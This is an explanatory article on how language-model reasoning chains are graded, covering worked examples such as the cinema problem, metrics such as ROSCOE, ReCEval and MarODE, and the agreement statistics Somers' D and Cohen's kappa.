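# Grading step-by-step reasoning with language models: Socratic prompts, reasoning graphs and agreement with human judges

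## Reasoning chains and how they are graded

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, is the sequence of steps a language model writes before or after its answer to a question. Models tend to solve more arithmetic and logic problems when they write out intermediate steps, and people can check the steps as well as the answer. Checking them by hand is slow and often takes expertise, so researchers increasingly use another language model to do it. Here, a grader is a language model, or a metric built on one, that scores a reasoning chain or its steps.

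*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), separates the query (everything the model received, including any documents it has to reason about) from the chain and the answer. The answer may be in a fixed format, such as a boxed number, or inside a closing sentence. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early set of automatic scores for reasoning, expresses the same division in symbols. The source *s* has *T* sentences, and the last step of the chain *h* = {*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ} is the final answer. Sometimes there is also a human-written solution, *r*, with its own steps.

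A step is a unit of the chain that a grader judges by itself. The boundaries between steps are largely a convention. Many graders split the chain at sentences or blank lines, but models lay out their work differently, so the same rule can produce a single sum from one model and a dense paragraph from another. Some researchers ask a language model to split the chain instead. The choice matters because marking a step wrong is much less informative when the step contains five calculations.

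### The cinema problem

One short chain shows most of the difficulties. Peter has 42 dollars for the week. Each time he goes to the cinema he pays 7 dollars for a ticket and 7 dollars for popcorn. How many times can he go? A model produced this chain, lightly reworded here:

1. He spends 7 × 2 = 14 dollars on popcorn.
2. That leaves 42 − 14 = 28 dollars for films.
3. He can go 28 / 7 = 4 times.

The right answer is 3. A visit costs 7 + 7 = 14 dollars, and 42 / 14 = 3. Four visits would cost 56 dollars, which Peter does not have.

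A grader that only redoes the arithmetic would find no errors in the chain: 7 × 2 is 14, 42 − 14 is 28, and 28 / 7 is 4. But step 1 labels the 14 as the popcorn bill, when it is the price of one ticket plus one popcorn. Read literally, step 1 means that Peter buys popcorn twice, which nothing in the question supports. Steps 2 and 3 follow reasonably from the wrong label, and the chain ends with popcorn for two visits and tickets for four.

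He, Zhang and Roth (2023) used this example in *SOCREVAL* to compare ways of prompting a grader. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* to test this kind of reasoning. They also trained their models to mark calculations in the text so that a calculator could overwrite the model's own result. One of these models produced the chain, which probably explains why its arithmetic is correct even though its reasoning about the popcorn is confused.

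Now suppose that Peter had 28 dollars. The same chain would put 14 dollars towards popcorn, leave 14 for films and arrive at 14 / 7 = 2 visits. This is correct, because 28 / 14 = 2, so a check of the final answer would pass the chain. But the reasoning is still flawed, because it assumes two portions of popcorn before working out the number of visits.

### Why the final answer is an incomplete test

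Checking final answers is inexpensive and leaves little room for opinion. Every GSM8K answer is a whole number, so a short program can mark thousands of solutions by matching strings. Marking the steps costs more and requires more judgment. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used only one dataset in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, partly because of the up-front cost of recruiting annotators who could judge reasoning accurately.

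A correct answer is weak evidence of correct steps. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "lucky guess" for a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty derivation. Some lucky guesses occur because the error doesn't affect the answer. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a generator of synthetic puzzles that mix logic and numbers, the answer is the larger of two quantities. The model miscalculates the smaller one, but the other is still larger, so the answer is correct. In other cases, the model misapplies a rule or reverses a relationship between two entities and still reaches the correct conclusion.

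A model may also get the right answer with little or no reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go to be where the people are. One option is "populated areas", which a model can pick by simple word association. If the question, or something very close to it, appeared in the training data, the model may be recalling the answer. The score is the same in all these cases, so it is a poor guide to what went wrong or right.

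A model can also get most of the steps right, slip once and end with a wrong answer. A test that checks only the answer scores this chain the same as one that was nonsense from the start. The marking program also sometimes fails to recognise a correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls final-answer matching simple but brittle for this reason, and notes that modern systems often add symbolic simplification so that two ways of writing the same quantity count as equal.

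Some tasks also have no final answer to match. In a proof, the statement to be proved is known in advance, so only the derivation can be graded. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give this as a reason for training a model to grade proofs directly.

Uesato and colleagues therefore distinguish two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems that a model answers wrongly. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which the chain contains at least one wrong step. Limiting the trace error rate to correct answers seems sound, because a tutoring program can easily discard worked solutions with wrong answers, but solutions that reach the right answer while teaching the wrong method are much harder to catch.

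### Who uses the grades

Evaluators want to know how well a model reasons and where it fails. Golovneva and colleagues began with the complaint that nobody knew how often the steps a model writes support its answer. A grader can be somewhat noisy on single chains and still be useful for evaluating a model, provided its errors are not all in the same direction.

Trainers use grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proper solution, and training reinforces the faulty derivation along with the answer. Wang and colleagues propose giving the reward only if the answer is correct and the derivation soundly leads to it. Shao and colleagues go further by making the grader's score the main part of the reward for proofs.

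Grades also help to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions, scored each with a trained grader (they call it a verifier) and returned the one with the highest score. Other researchers call this best-of-*N* selection. Uesato and colleagues combine it with voting. If *p*ᵢ is the grader's estimate that solution *i* is correct, they choose the final answer *f* for which

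Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over all solutions ending in *f*,

is largest, and then return the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Say that five attempts at the cinema problem come back. Three end in 4, with estimates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in 3, with estimates of 0.7 and 0.6. A plain majority vote picks 4. The weighted vote picks 3, by 1.3 to 0.8, and returns the solution rated 0.7.

A system can also grade unfinished chains, dropping the poor ones and extending the rest. All of these methods search for whatever scores highest, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that with enough attempts, the search may find a bad solution that the grader wrongly scores highly. This weakness matters less to evaluators.

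### The choices behind every grader

**What the grader compares the chain with.** Reference-based grading uses a human-written model solution. One of the scores in *ROSCOE* works roughly like this: turn each step into a vector that represents its meaning, find the most similar step in the reference, rescale that similarity to lie between 0 and 1, and average over the chain. In symbols, with cos for the cosine similarity of two vectors, the score is

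(1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)] / 2.

Reference-free grading does not use a worked solution, though the grader may still receive the correct final answer. The usual argument for it is cost, but He and colleagues also object to references in principle, because good solutions are often not unique. Someone could solve the cinema problem by dividing 42 by 14, or by subtracting 14 from 42 until nothing is left, and a comparison with one of these solutions may mark down the other. Open research problems have no reference solution at all.

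Grading methods differ in how much of a chain the grader judges at once. In holistic grading, the grader judges the whole chain in a single pass, while in step-by-step grading it judges each step in light of the question and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier also describe an intermediate format, in which the grader reads the whole chain and identifies the first wrong step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) object to a single score for a chain because it does not locate the error.

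A step can be hard to grade when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. In the cinema problem, step 2 would be right if Peter really had spent 14 dollars on popcorn, because he would then have 28 left. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by looking at a step's premises, meaning the earlier steps or facts in the question that it depends on. They call a mistake made in the step itself a native error. A step that is valid in itself but rests on an earlier wrong step has an accumulation error. Step 1 therefore contains the native error, and steps 2 and 3 have accumulation errors. A common way to get one score for the whole chain is to take the lowest step score, on the view that an argument is as good as its weakest step.

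**Graders can be prompted or trained.** A prompted grader is a general-purpose model with written instructions. The plain version in *SOCREVAL* shows the model one graded example, asks whether the response answers the question "in a well-justified manner" and requests a score from 1 (incomprehensible and wrong) to 5 (clear and correct). A trained grader learns from chains that are already labelled, so the source of the labels matters a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers alone, so lucky guesses were labelled as good solutions, a flaw they acknowledge. Uesato and colleagues also had people mark the first major mistake in each solution, and used those marks to train a process reward model, which scores every step. Prompting is easier to set up and to move to a new subject, while training requires labelled data but can teach a model a standard that is hard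 to convey in instructions.

A grader can output a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, or a score, which has more levels. The extra levels help with ranking, and a cut-off turns a score into a verdict. Some graders give more than one output. Wang and colleagues ask for separate verdicts on the derivation and the final answer, and accept a solution only if both are positive. The proof grader of Shao and colleagues lists the problems it has found, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

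These choices are mostly independent of each other, and graders in use combine them in different ways:

| Grader | Sees, besides the chain | Judges | Made by | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, plain prompt | the question | whole chain | prompting | score from 1 to 5 |
| Cobbe and colleagues | the question | whole chain | training on final-answer labels | probability of being correct |
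| Uesato and colleagues, process reward model | the question | each step | training on human labels | probability that the steps so far are correct |
| Wang and colleagues, general-purpose models | the question and the correct answer | whole chain | prompting | two verdicts |
| Shao and colleagues | the question and a rubric | whole proof | training on expert scores | list of problems, then 0, 0.5 or 1 |

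### Explaining before or after the answer

Reasoning chains come in two formats, and the format affects what a grader is judging. In explain-then-predict, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, while in predict-then-explain it answers first and then writes reasoning to justify the answer.

The distinction is older than today's models. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another, and built systems of both kinds. One predicted a label and then explained it. In the other, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. They considered the second design more natural and thought it gave better grounds for trusting that a correct label had been reached for the right reasons.

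*SOCREVAL* contains an example of each format. In the first, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The chain first calculates that she uses 7 eggs and has 9 left to sell, then gives the answer of 18 dollars. In the second, the model receives a report of an American football game, the question of who scored the first touchdown, and a proposed answer, Chaz Schilens. It must then explain whether the report supports that answer, and it points out that Schilens caught the touchdown pass.

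Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, explain that the order matters because a language model writes from left to right. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot change it, though explanations in the worked examples that the model reads beforehand still can. A grader that finds a flaw in such a chain can't conclude from it that the answer is wrong. With explain-then-predict, a mistake in the steps can carry through to the answer, as it does for Peter. Current reasoning models mostly follow this order. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a typical training prompt, with instructions to put the reasoning in one marked block and the answer alone in another block after it.

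Reasoning written before an answer does not have to determine that answer. In one of Ye and Durrett's examples, a model is asked which of two men was older. It correctly writes that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then wrongly answers Atzerodt. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness. A chain is valid if its steps are correct and fit together, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach the answer. One way to test faithfulness is to alter a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. A grader that only reads the finished text cannot run this test, so its grade is evidence about the written reasoning, and only indirectly about how the model reached its answer.

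## What counts as a good reasoning step

Two graders can disagree about a step because they are looking for different faults. One may compare the step with the question and the other with the line before it, and researchers have often used the same word for both checks. Lee and Hockenmaier wrote their survey partly to sort out this vocabulary. They group the criteria into four qualities:

- Factuality: the step agrees with the information in the query. The first version of the survey called this groundedness.
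- Validity: the step contains no mistake of logic or calculation.
- Coherence: the earlier steps supply whatever the step relies on.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

A step can fail on several of these at once, but the faults are different. The survey gives the example of a step that falsely states that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the query includes a document that gives the year as 1955, the step has a factuality error. It has a validity error if earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, because those premises lead to 1955. To name the fault, a grader therefore has to know whether the conflicting information came from the query or from earlier steps.

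Validity has a strict and a loose definition. The strict one requires the earlier steps to entail the new step, so that it must be true if they are. The loose one requires only that the new step not contradict the earlier ones, so irrelevant remarks also count as valid. In mathematics, validity usually means correct working. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking validity explicitly and mechanically wherever the task allows, rather than judging whether a step looks plausible.

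Utility also has two meanings. A step makes progress if it belongs to a correct solution, and its value is the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point. Graders can check progress directly in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 belongs to a correct solution because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. For most problems nobody has a list of all the solutions, so researchers often estimate value instead. One way is to let a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. This requires a known answer, but nobody has to label the steps.

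Useful chains are not always valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an error.

Other terms overlap with these four. "Faithfulness" is probably the most inconsistently used. Nwadike and colleagues contrast it with validity, while Golovneva and colleagues use it for a score that measures how closely the steps resemble the question. Others use it to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which combines factuality and validity. Two graders that both report faithfulness may therefore measure very different things. "Hallucination" sometimes means any nonsensical output and sometimes only a claim that the source doesn't support.

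### Four hard cases

In the cinema problem, a simple test case, Peter has 42 dollars and pays 7 for a ticket and 7 for popcorn at each visit. The table applies Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions to four steps that a model might write when solving it.

| Step | Factuality | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant: "Popcorn costs the same as a ticket." | pass | pass | pass | fail |
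| Valid, from a false premise: "That leaves 42 − 14 = 28 dollars for films." | unclear | pass | pass | fail |
| After a skipped step: "42 / 14 = 3", with no mention of where 14 came from | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Repeated: "So one visit costs 14 dollars", just after 7 + 7 = 14 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

All four steps pass on validity, so a grader that checked only the logic would accept every one of them.

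The remark about popcorn prices follows from the question, but the solution does not need it. The two readings of utility give different results here. The remark makes no progress, but a grader trained to estimate the chance of a correct answer may still score it well, because that chance is about as high after the remark as before. Only the change in the estimate would show that the step added nothing. True facts from outside the question are harder to classify. Golovneva and colleagues would call it a hallucination if the model had written that a week has seven days, because their definition covers information that is absent from the problem and either wrong or irrelevant.

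The second step is the accumulation error from the faulty chain. It is unclear whether the step counts as factual, because it describes a different situation from the one in the question. Flagging only the earlier step about popcorn would help someone find the source of the mistake, but it wouldn't warn someone about to rely on the 28 dollars that the figure is wrong.

People are most likely to disagree about a step that skips over needed reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier consider such a step incoherent but still valid, since a reader can eventually deduce it from the question. A grader that required each step to follow directly from the written text might also mark it invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier acknowledge that coherence is more subjective than the other qualities. For example, annotators of one dataset marked the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary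 step, while annotators of another marked it as unnecessary.

Entailment checks can miss repetition. Every statement entails itself, so a chain that restated one correct step ten times would pass. Golovneva and colleagues distinguish repetition, where a step paraphrases an earlier one, from redundancy, where a step contains information that the answer doesn't require. Lee and Hockenmaier connect both to informativeness, which is whether a step adds something new that helps reach the answer, and regard informativeness as closely related to utility.

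Researchers now often give definitions like these to a language model as a rubric. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), several models scored reasoning chains for 100 exam questions, produced before and after a new kind of training, from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities. Every judge gave the chains produced after training higher scores on all four. This is consistent with a real improvement, but the same pattern would also appear if each judge's four scores reflected one overall assessment. The criteria also overlap. For example, the factuality scale in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) deducts points for unsupported assumptions, which could also count against validity.

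### ROSCOE and ReCEval

Before researchers commonly asked large language models to grade reasoning, they built scores from smaller models that turn text into vectors or classify pairs of sentences. ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, has 18 such scores in four families, each score between 0 and 1.

The semantic alignment scores compare individual steps or words with the sentences of the question or with earlier steps. Some of these scores fall when a step resembles nothing in the question. The semantic similarity scores mostly compare whole texts, such as the full chain and the full question. For the logical inference scores, a classifier estimates the probability that two sentences contradict each other, and the pair with the highest probability determines the chain's score. The language coherence scores measure grammar and how predictable the wording is to GPT-2, a language model from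 2019. They measure fluency rather than logical coherence, so a smoothly written chain with a missing premise can score well.

One of the similarity scores is aimed at repeated steps. With cos again standing for cosine similarity, it is

(1 − max cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)) / 2,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of steps with *j* earlier than *i*. If one step copies another, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. If even the most similar pair has a cosine of 0, the score is 0.5, so a chain without any repetition may get only half marks. The numbers need interpreting before anyone can use them as grades.

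Similarity is also a poor measure of truth. "Peter spends 14 dollars on popcorn" and "Peter spends 7 dollars on popcorn" probably have very similar vectors, but they can't both be true of the same visit.

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the ROSCOE scores on human-written solutions that they had deliberately damaged, for example by repeating a step or changing a calculation. They measured agreement with Somers' D, a rank correlation based on how often a grader orders pairs of solutions as the labels do. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On six datasets, the best ROSCOE score had a correlation between 0.79 and 1.00, while older text-comparison metrics reached at most 0.51. The 1.00 came from a dataset in which the repetition scores caught every duplicated step.

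The results were lower, at 0.54 to 0.82, for errors that people had marked in chains written by models. Even these are high estimates, because each is the best result over several scores and all the error types in a dataset. When He and colleagues later compared ROSCOE with ratings of overall quality, the best score for each dataset averaged only 0.26.

A score threshold that worked on one dataset could fail on another. For one combination of score and error, Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95, which suited a set of science explanations, would mark almost every chain in a commonsense dataset as damaged, including the intact ones. The scores could rank chains within a dataset reasonably well, but they were much less suited to deciding whether a single chain was damaged.

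ReCEval, which Prasad and colleagues published in 2023, focuses on correctness and informativeness. It divides each step into content units, roughly a clause each, and separates the conclusion from its premises. In "a visit costs 14 dollars and Peter has 42, so he can go three times", the first two clauses are premises and the last is the conclusion. A classifier then estimates whether the premises entail the conclusion. ReCEval also checks for contradictions with earlier steps. These checks come closer to measuring validity than comparing vectors does, because a conclusion can share most of its words with the premises and still not follow from them.

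For informativeness, ReCEval measures how much easier a step makes it to predict the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier give the general form. One model, *g*, learns to predict the answer *a* from the question *q* and a piece of text *t*, and a second model, *g*′, learns to do so without *t*. The information gain is

log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*) − log *g*′(*a* | *q*).

ReCEval applies this measure to a step by treating the earlier steps as already known. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. Repeating the step would leave the probability at about 0.6, for a gain of about zero, so the measure detects repetition that an entailment check misses. A step that makes the answer harder to predict has a negative gain.

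The formula measures informativeness relative to the answer the model gave, which may be wrong. In the cinema chain, the step "that leaves 28 dollars for films" makes the wrong answer of 4 visits much easier to predict, so it could be highly informative but have little utility. Information gain therefore has to be combined with a correctness check, as it is in ReCEval.

### Which faults matter most to human raters

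In an appendix, *SOCREVAL* examines how much each of these qualities matters, using the human-rated chains released with ROSCOE. Expert annotators had rated each chain's overall quality and marked particular kinds of error. The table shows how strongly the main error types correlate with overall quality, measured by Somers' D. DROP contains questions about passages such as the football report, and Cosmos QA tests commonsense reading of everyday stories.

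| Error | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Incoherence | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Factuality | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Logic | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Commonsense | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Redundancy | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Hallucination | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
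| Grammar | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The overall rating is linked most strongly to missing steps and incoherence, and on average much less strongly to factual and logical errors. I'm wary of concluding from this that people care more about gaps than about false statements.

ROSCOE counts a step as missing only if it is needed to reach the correct answer. One example asks how many pairs of legs there are on a farm with 10 two-legged and 15 four-legged animals. A chain that stops after counting 80 legs leaves out the division by two and gets the wrong answer. He and colleagues also found that raters gave clearly lower marks to GSM8K chains with wrong answers. The missing-step label may therefore partly reflect a wrong answer, and a gap the reader can easily fill, like the unexplained 14 in the cinema problem, may matter much less.

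"Incoherence" is also broader here than in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey because it includes steps that contradict each other. In Golovneva and colleagues' example, all of a reactor's graphite is inside the reactor in one step, but some of it is outside in another. Under the survey's definitions, this would be a failure of validity.

A low correlation with ratings doesn't mean that a type of error is minor. Even a serious error can't explain much of the variation in ratings if annotators rarely mark it. Arithmetic errors have a correlation of only 0.06 on GSM8K, probably because the model that wrote those chains used a calculator and so made few arithmetic errors. Newer models make different mistakes, which could change the ranking.

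Grammar has almost no relation to overall quality on any of the four datasets, which is a reason to give ROSCOE's fluency scores little weight.

### Later tests of the metrics

ROSCOE achieved its near-perfect results on reasoning chains damaged in fairly mechanical ways. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tried alterations that they considered closer to human lapses. They had five language models explain the verdicts on 8,600 fact-checked political claims, using three versions of the prompt, which gave 25,800 chains per model. They applied up to six of 14 alterations to each chain, such as confusing the order of events, adding a fluent digression, swapping a key concept or drawing an unsupported conclusion. An intact chain had a target score of 1, and each alteration lowered the target by 0.1.

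Across models and datasets, the average of the ROSCOE scores had a Somers' D of only about 0.06 to 0.10 with these targets. ReCEval stayed below 0.05. Nandi and colleagues' proposed metric, MarODE, reached 0.24 to 0.29.

MarODE is the equal-weighted average of three parts. The first simulates random walks between steps, in which a jump to a similar step is more likely, and measures how often the walk lands on a neighbouring step. In a chain that develops gradually, neighbours should resemble each other. The second part combines a penalty for repeated words with a running estimate, *p*, of whether the chain keeps a consistent direction. The estimate starts at 0.5 and changes according to

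d*p*/d*t* = ρ(*S*ᵢ − 0.5) *p*(1 − *p*).

Here ρ sets how fast the estimate changes, and *S*ᵢ is above 0.5 when a classifier finds more entailment than contradiction between a step and the one before it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) slows the change as the estimate approaches 0 or 1, so one odd step can't easily overturn a long chain. The third part of the metric compares each step with the supplied evidence. It contributed less than expected, and the metric did better without it for three of the five models.

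The drop for ROSCOE is real, but comparing 1.00 with 0.10 exaggerates it. Golovneva and colleagues reported the best score on the most detectable kind of damage, while Nandi and colleagues tested an average score on a random mixture. The subject matter also differed, and the new targets are crude, since a stray hyphen lowers a chain's target score as much as an unsupported conclusion does. The test also somewhat favored MarODE, whose parts respond to disorder and repetition, because the 14 alterations included reordering and duplicating steps.

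Human ratings are a better test. Three experts rated 600 chains, 150 from each of four datasets:

| Dataset | MarODE | ROSCOE average | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science explanations) | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

MarODE leads on three of the four, and ReCEval on the other, but none of the correlations is high. Nandi and colleagues also tested a language-model judge, whose correlation stayed below 0.08 on every dataset. That judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters and had to give a number without explanation, so its result is weak evidence about larger judges that reason before they score.

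Another response to ROSCOE's weaknesses is to keep its scores and learn how to weight them, as Mohta, de Silva and colleagues did at Amazon in 2024 with *ReScorer*. They were classifying products under written policies and wanted to treat a poor explanation as a warning that the classification might be wrong. ReScorer feeds 14 ROSCOE scores into a logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each score and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They compared it with a judge based on Claude 2, which they prompted several times to rate each explanation good or bad. The explanation's score was the share of good verdicts.

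The human labels were very lopsided. Of 2,962 explanations, annotators rated 2,906 as high quality, 4 as medium and 52 as low. Mohta and colleagues therefore added bad examples by pairing products with the wrong explanations. An easy mismatch usually took its explanation from a different task, while a hard one used the same task but a different product. They held back a fifth of the data for testing, with these values of Somers' D:

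| Test data | ReScorer | Claude judge | ROSCOE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| With easy mismatches | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| With hard mismatches | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| With both | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Mohta and colleagues say the last row shows 7% better alignment with human judgment than the Claude judge. The 7% is a difference of 0.07 in the correlation, and two thirds of the examples used to calculate it are artificial mismatches that no person rated. On the human labels alone, ReScorer did worse than the judge. Training it only on human labels raised its correlation on them to 0.22, about level with the judge, but it then did much worse on the mismatches. A fifth of the data contains only about ten explanations that people rated as low, so the human-only figures are very noisy; random scores got −0.31 on the same test.

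The case for ReScorer is stronger on cost. Mohta and colleagues estimated that computing the ROSCOE scores would cost $225 per million explanations, compared with $2,000 for the judge at the prices of the time. ReScorer can also correct for scores that are misleading in a particular task. For example, one satisfactory explanation noted that a product was a pack of glue bars, while the policy covered glue guns that dispense hot glue. It got low marks for repetition because it reused the same few words, which is hard to avoid when comparing a product with a policy.

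## Measuring agreement with human judgement

The correlations quoted so far for ROSCOE, ReCEval and other graders compare each grader's scores with human ratings of the same reasoning chains. Their meaning depends on who the raters were, what question they answered and which statistic was used.

### The ratings released with ROSCOE

In 2022 Golovneva and colleagues collected expert ratings of reasoning chains from five datasets. Four of these datasets became a common test for later graders. A later study by He and colleagues left out the fifth, a set of questions about everyday stories, because its annotations had not been released with the rest.

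| Set | Chains | What the questions test | Chains missing a step | Chains with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | arithmetic | 81 | 56 |
| e-SNLI | 151 | whether one sentence follows from another | 40 | 15 |
| DROP | 210 | reading a passage, often with counting or sorting | 109 | 19 |
| Cosmos QA | 195 | common sense about everyday stories | 99 | 44 |

Models of the GPT-3 generation wrote all the chains. The GSM8K chains came from the 175-billion-parameter model that also produced the cinema solution. For the other three sets, Golovneva and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples and asked it to explain whether a proposed answer was right. Some of these explanations barely count as chains. In one DROP passage, Kris Brown kicks field goals of 53, 24 and 40 yards, and the proposed answer to how many he kicked is 3. GPT-3's whole explanation is that he kicked 4, so the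 answer is no.

Golovneva and colleagues used five expert annotators after finding it hard to get accurate work from anonymous crowd workers, even at an average of more than $30 an hour. The experts took about two and a half minutes per chain. They scored each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence, then answered nine yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it repeated an earlier one. For arithmetic, they were told to ignore problems carried over from earlier steps, so that label covers only errors a step introduces.

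The overall score depends heavily on the rater's judgement. The reasoning chain about the cinema, which confuses the price of a visit with the price of popcorn, got a 2. In another GSM8K problem, a team plays 22 games and wins 8 more than it loses. The chain lets *x* be the number of wins, writes *x* + *x* + 8 = 22, finds *x* = 7 and answers 7. If it had let *x* be the number of losses, the same equation would have led to the right answer, 15. This chain got a 1, the score for "incomprehensible and wrong", though its mistake looks no worse than the one in the cinema problem.

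In their account of the annotation, Golovneva and colleagues don't report how often two experts gave the same chain the same score, which would be useful to know. They also don't say how many of the five experts rated each chain.

Some error labels are also very rare. He and colleagues list a correlation of 0.98 for the ROSCOE score that best detects repetition in the GSM8K chains, but only two of those 200 chains contain a repeated step.

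### Somers' D

Somers' D compares pairs of chains. A pair is concordant if the grader and the humans prefer the same chain, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. Then

*D* = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs to which the humans gave different scores).

Suppose that humans and a grader score five chains like this:

| Chain | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
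| Grader score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Five chains make ten pairs. The humans tied P and Q, which leaves nine. The grader prefers R to Q and the humans prefer Q to R, so that pair is discordant. The grader tied two of the nine pairs, P with R and S with T. These are neither concordant nor discordant, but they stay in the denominator. The other six pairs are concordant, so *D* = (6 − 1) / 9 = 0.56.

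If the roles are swapped, *D* becomes 5/8, or 0.63, because the denominator then contains the eight pairs to which the *grader* gave different scores. The difference can be much larger. A grader that gave 5 to the first four chains and 1 to the last would get 4/9, or 0.44, with the human scores in the usual role, but a perfect 4/4 with the roles swapped, because the denominator would leave out the pairs that the grader scored equally. Both Golovneva and colleagues and He and colleagues put the human label first, which penalises a grader for ties that the humans did not make.

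Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D over the better-known Kendall's tau because of ties among the human labels. Many of these labels record only whether a reasoning chain contains an error, so most pairs of chains can be tied. In its simplest form, tau divides by the total number of pairs, including the tied ones. If a grader gives two sound chains 0.9 and 0.8 and two faulty chains 0.3 and 0.2, it separates sound from faulty perfectly, but tau is only 4/6, or 0.67, because the human labels tie two of the six pairs. Somers' D excludes those two pairs, so it is 4/4, or 1.

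*D* depends only on the order of the scores, so a grader that always scores one point too high is not penalised. If the humans give 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the grader gives 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the two never agree on a score, but *D* is 1. The exception is at the top of the scale, because the grader cannot go above 5. If the human scores are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the grader gives 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. It no longer separates the 4 from the 5s, and *D* falls to 7/9, or 0.78.

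Overrating some chains more than others does more harm than overrating them all equally. He et al. found that GPT-4 with a plain prompt rated chains with correct answers about as people did, but overrated those with wrong answers. This moves bad chains above mediocre ones in the ranking, which lowers Somers' D.

### Cohen's kappa

Many graders give verdicts instead of scores. The obvious measure of agreement is then the share of verdicts on which two judges agree, but this share can be high even when the judges find different faults. If nearly every step is sound, two judges who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly every step.

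Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the expected agreement,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two judges check the same 100 steps. Both pass 91 and both fail 1. The first judge alone fails 4, and the second alone fails another 4. They agree on 92 steps, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each judge passes 95 steps and fails 5. If they had passed and failed steps at random at these rates, they would both pass a given step with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05. These add up to *p*ₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

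The same 92% agreement can give a very different kappa. If both judges passed 46 steps, both failed another 46 and again disagreed on the other eight, four each way, expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. If the second judge in the first example had passed all 100 steps, raw agreement would have risen to 95%, but kappa would have dropped to zero.

Kappa therefore helps detect graders that pass everything. When faults are rare, though, it depends on only a few steps. In the first example, at least one judge failed nine steps, but both failed only one of them. The low kappa fairly describes how the judges handle faults, but reflects little of their agreement on the 91 steps that both passed.

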